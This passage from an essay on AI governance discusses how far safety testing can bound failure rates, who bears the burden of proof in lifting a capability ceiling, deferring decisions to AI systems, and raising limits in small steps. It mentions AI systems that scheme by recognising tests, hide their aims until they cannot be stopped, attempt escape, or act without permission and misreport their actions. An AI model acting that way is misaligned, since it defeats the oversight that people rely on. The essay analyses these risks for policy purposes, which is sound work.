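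The length of each trial also limits how much testing can show. In 90 days, 1,000 copies of a system can finish 90,000 one-day tasks but only 3,000 month-long ones. If no task failed, testers could put the failure rate below 1 in 30,000 for the short tasks but only below 1 in 1,000 for the long ones. Yet long tasks need testing most. OpenAI found that its long-running model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

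Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is weak assurance for a system in wide use. If its copies carry out a million tasks a day, that rate allows 100 failures daily. Most would be minor, but testers cannot wait for a catastrophic one, so they have to use small failures to estimate how likely a large one is.

The bound also covers only conditions like those in the tests. A scheming system that recognised every test could pass all 30,000. If experts put the chance of this at 2%, more clean trials of the same kind would not lower that estimate. Lowering it would take different evidence, such as a reliable way to read a system's aims from its internal workings. Clean trials at human level would not establish that the same methods work on superhuman systems either.

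### Burden of proof and the right to decide

People who review safety cases can approve an unsound method or reject a sound one. Suppose half of the proposed methods are sound, and reviewers approve 95% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones. About one approved method in ten is then unsound. If a second, independent panel with the same error rates also has to agree, the figure falls to about one in 90, but the two panels together reject almost 10% of the sound methods instead of 5%. This is a good trade when approving an unsound method may be irreversible and rejecting a sound one causes a delay, though the people who die during a long delay are a real loss.

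A rejected developer can apply again whether or not its method is sound. If a developer with an unsound method applies every year and has a 10% chance of approval each time, it has a 41% chance of being approved within five years. Waiting costs companies money, so they would keep applying. Reviewers should see the reasons for earlier rejections and demand new evidence each time.

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, but in court it usually falls on whoever wants development stopped. Florida's attorney general, for example, had to persuade the judge when he sought an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties had approved its safeguards. The terms of the ceiling also determine who carries the burden. If it lasts until governments vote to lift it, those who want to resume development have to win the vote, but if it expires unless governments renew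 it, that falls to those who want to keep it.

Under a consensus rule like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China would both have to agree before lifting a ceiling, so either could keep it in place. That guards against resuming development too early, but a country that expected to lose the race could refuse indefinitely. Other countries would bear the risk without a vote unless they joined the treaty's council.

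Company leaders disagree about how much of the decision belongs to governments. Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far AI should exceed people, but their proposal relies on standards that developers share. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, which might administer those standards. Diario TI reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic instead wants a law under which public agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block their training or release. His plan is better suited to lifting a ceiling, because an agreement among companies would leave the decision to those who gain most from lifting it.

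OpenAI's rules allow competition to influence safety decisions. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that under the company's 2025 framework, management makes the final decision and may adjust the requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk does not rise. Companies do sometimes choose caution. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and went ahead without permission, and Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But GPT-6.1 Astra's faults would also have annoyed customers, and Altman treated the cancellation as normal business. A company would find it harder to hold back a profitable model whose dangers customers never noticed.

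A suspected covert project would distort the decision too. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Suppose that resuming now carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, that another year of research would cut this to 6%, and that a secret project that succeeded during the year would carry a 50% risk. If resuming would remove the threat of a secret project, waiting is better only if the chance of such a success is below about 9%. Officials who wanted to resume would therefore have a reason to exaggerate the threat, using intelligence that few people could check. A treaty could require that, before anyone cites a suspected project as grounds for resuming, inspectors visit the site and members try to shut down any project found there.

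### Handing the decision to AI systems

People may never be able to judge a safety case for a system far more capable than they are. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* explores an alternative, in which people hand the research and most of the related decisions to AI systems. These systems would develop their own successors, deal with dangers from other projects and choose when to advance capabilities. People could still correct them and would still decide long-term questions of value, such as how to govern the world.

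Redwood would hand over to systems only slightly above the minimum ability required, and probably no smarter than top human experts, because more capable systems are more likely to scheme and harder to oversee. A ceiling at that level would permit such systems. They would need good, though not perfect, judgement on questions where nobody can check the answer. Redwood hopes they would make their successors wiser and better aligned, and that each later generation would do the same. Redwood's post uses the term "Basin of Good Deference" for the set of starting points from which this works. Its author is fairly confident that something like it exists but unsure how hard it is to reach.

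Keeping each generation in the basin also takes work. The extra effort might be negligible, or ten times what the capability gain requires. The first systems would therefore need some lead over rival projects. The author guesses that after a good start, with about a month's lead, they would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks.

That guess covers only the period after a good start, and in the post Redwood mostly sets aside scheming, which it considers a large part of the difficulty. Even a 90% chance of success leaves a 10% chance of failure, a thousand times the limit in the safety case above. Redwood is mainly considering what to do in a rush, and says that more time for safety work would be much better. A ceiling is supposed to provide that time, so governments would have less reason to accept such odds with one in place.

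They could use partial deference instead, trusting AI systems with some tasks while people keep others, such as strategic choices. For example, AI reviewers might be allowed to reject a safety case but not to approve one. A scheming reviewer could then delay development but could not by itself authorise a dangerous system.

### Leaving in small steps

Governments have good reason to raise the ceiling a little at a time, because reviewers may approve a case that looks sound but proves wrong. Small steps would also limit the jump in capability that stockpiled chips could cause. OpenAI took a similar approach in August, when it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to study its models' behaviour and test its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI's expanded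 monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. Staff had to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

At each step, governments would set a new limit, require a safety case and then wait for failures to appear. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much more capable model to build its successor. That is long enough to test many short tasks but would reveal little about failures that take months to develop.

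It should be easier to stop again than to keep raising the ceiling. The United States and China might both have to approve each increase, while either could halt one alone. Some events could trigger a halt automatically, such as an escape attempt or a model that proved far more capable than its developer predicted in the safety case. Governments would also have to keep their inspectors, chip records and legal powers once they began raising the ceiling, even if these seemed a waste of money after several uneventful increases.

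A step up in capability is easiest to reverse while the new system stays in a secured site. Governments can have a model there switched off, but they cannot recall a stolen copy or make people forget a method the model has discovered. New systems should therefore stay in secured sites until they pass the next review, and public release should come last. Small steps offer much less protection against a system that hides its aims until people can no longer stop it. Such a system would have a clean record on earlier steps, so reviewers would have to judge in advance which step could leave people unable to stop it.
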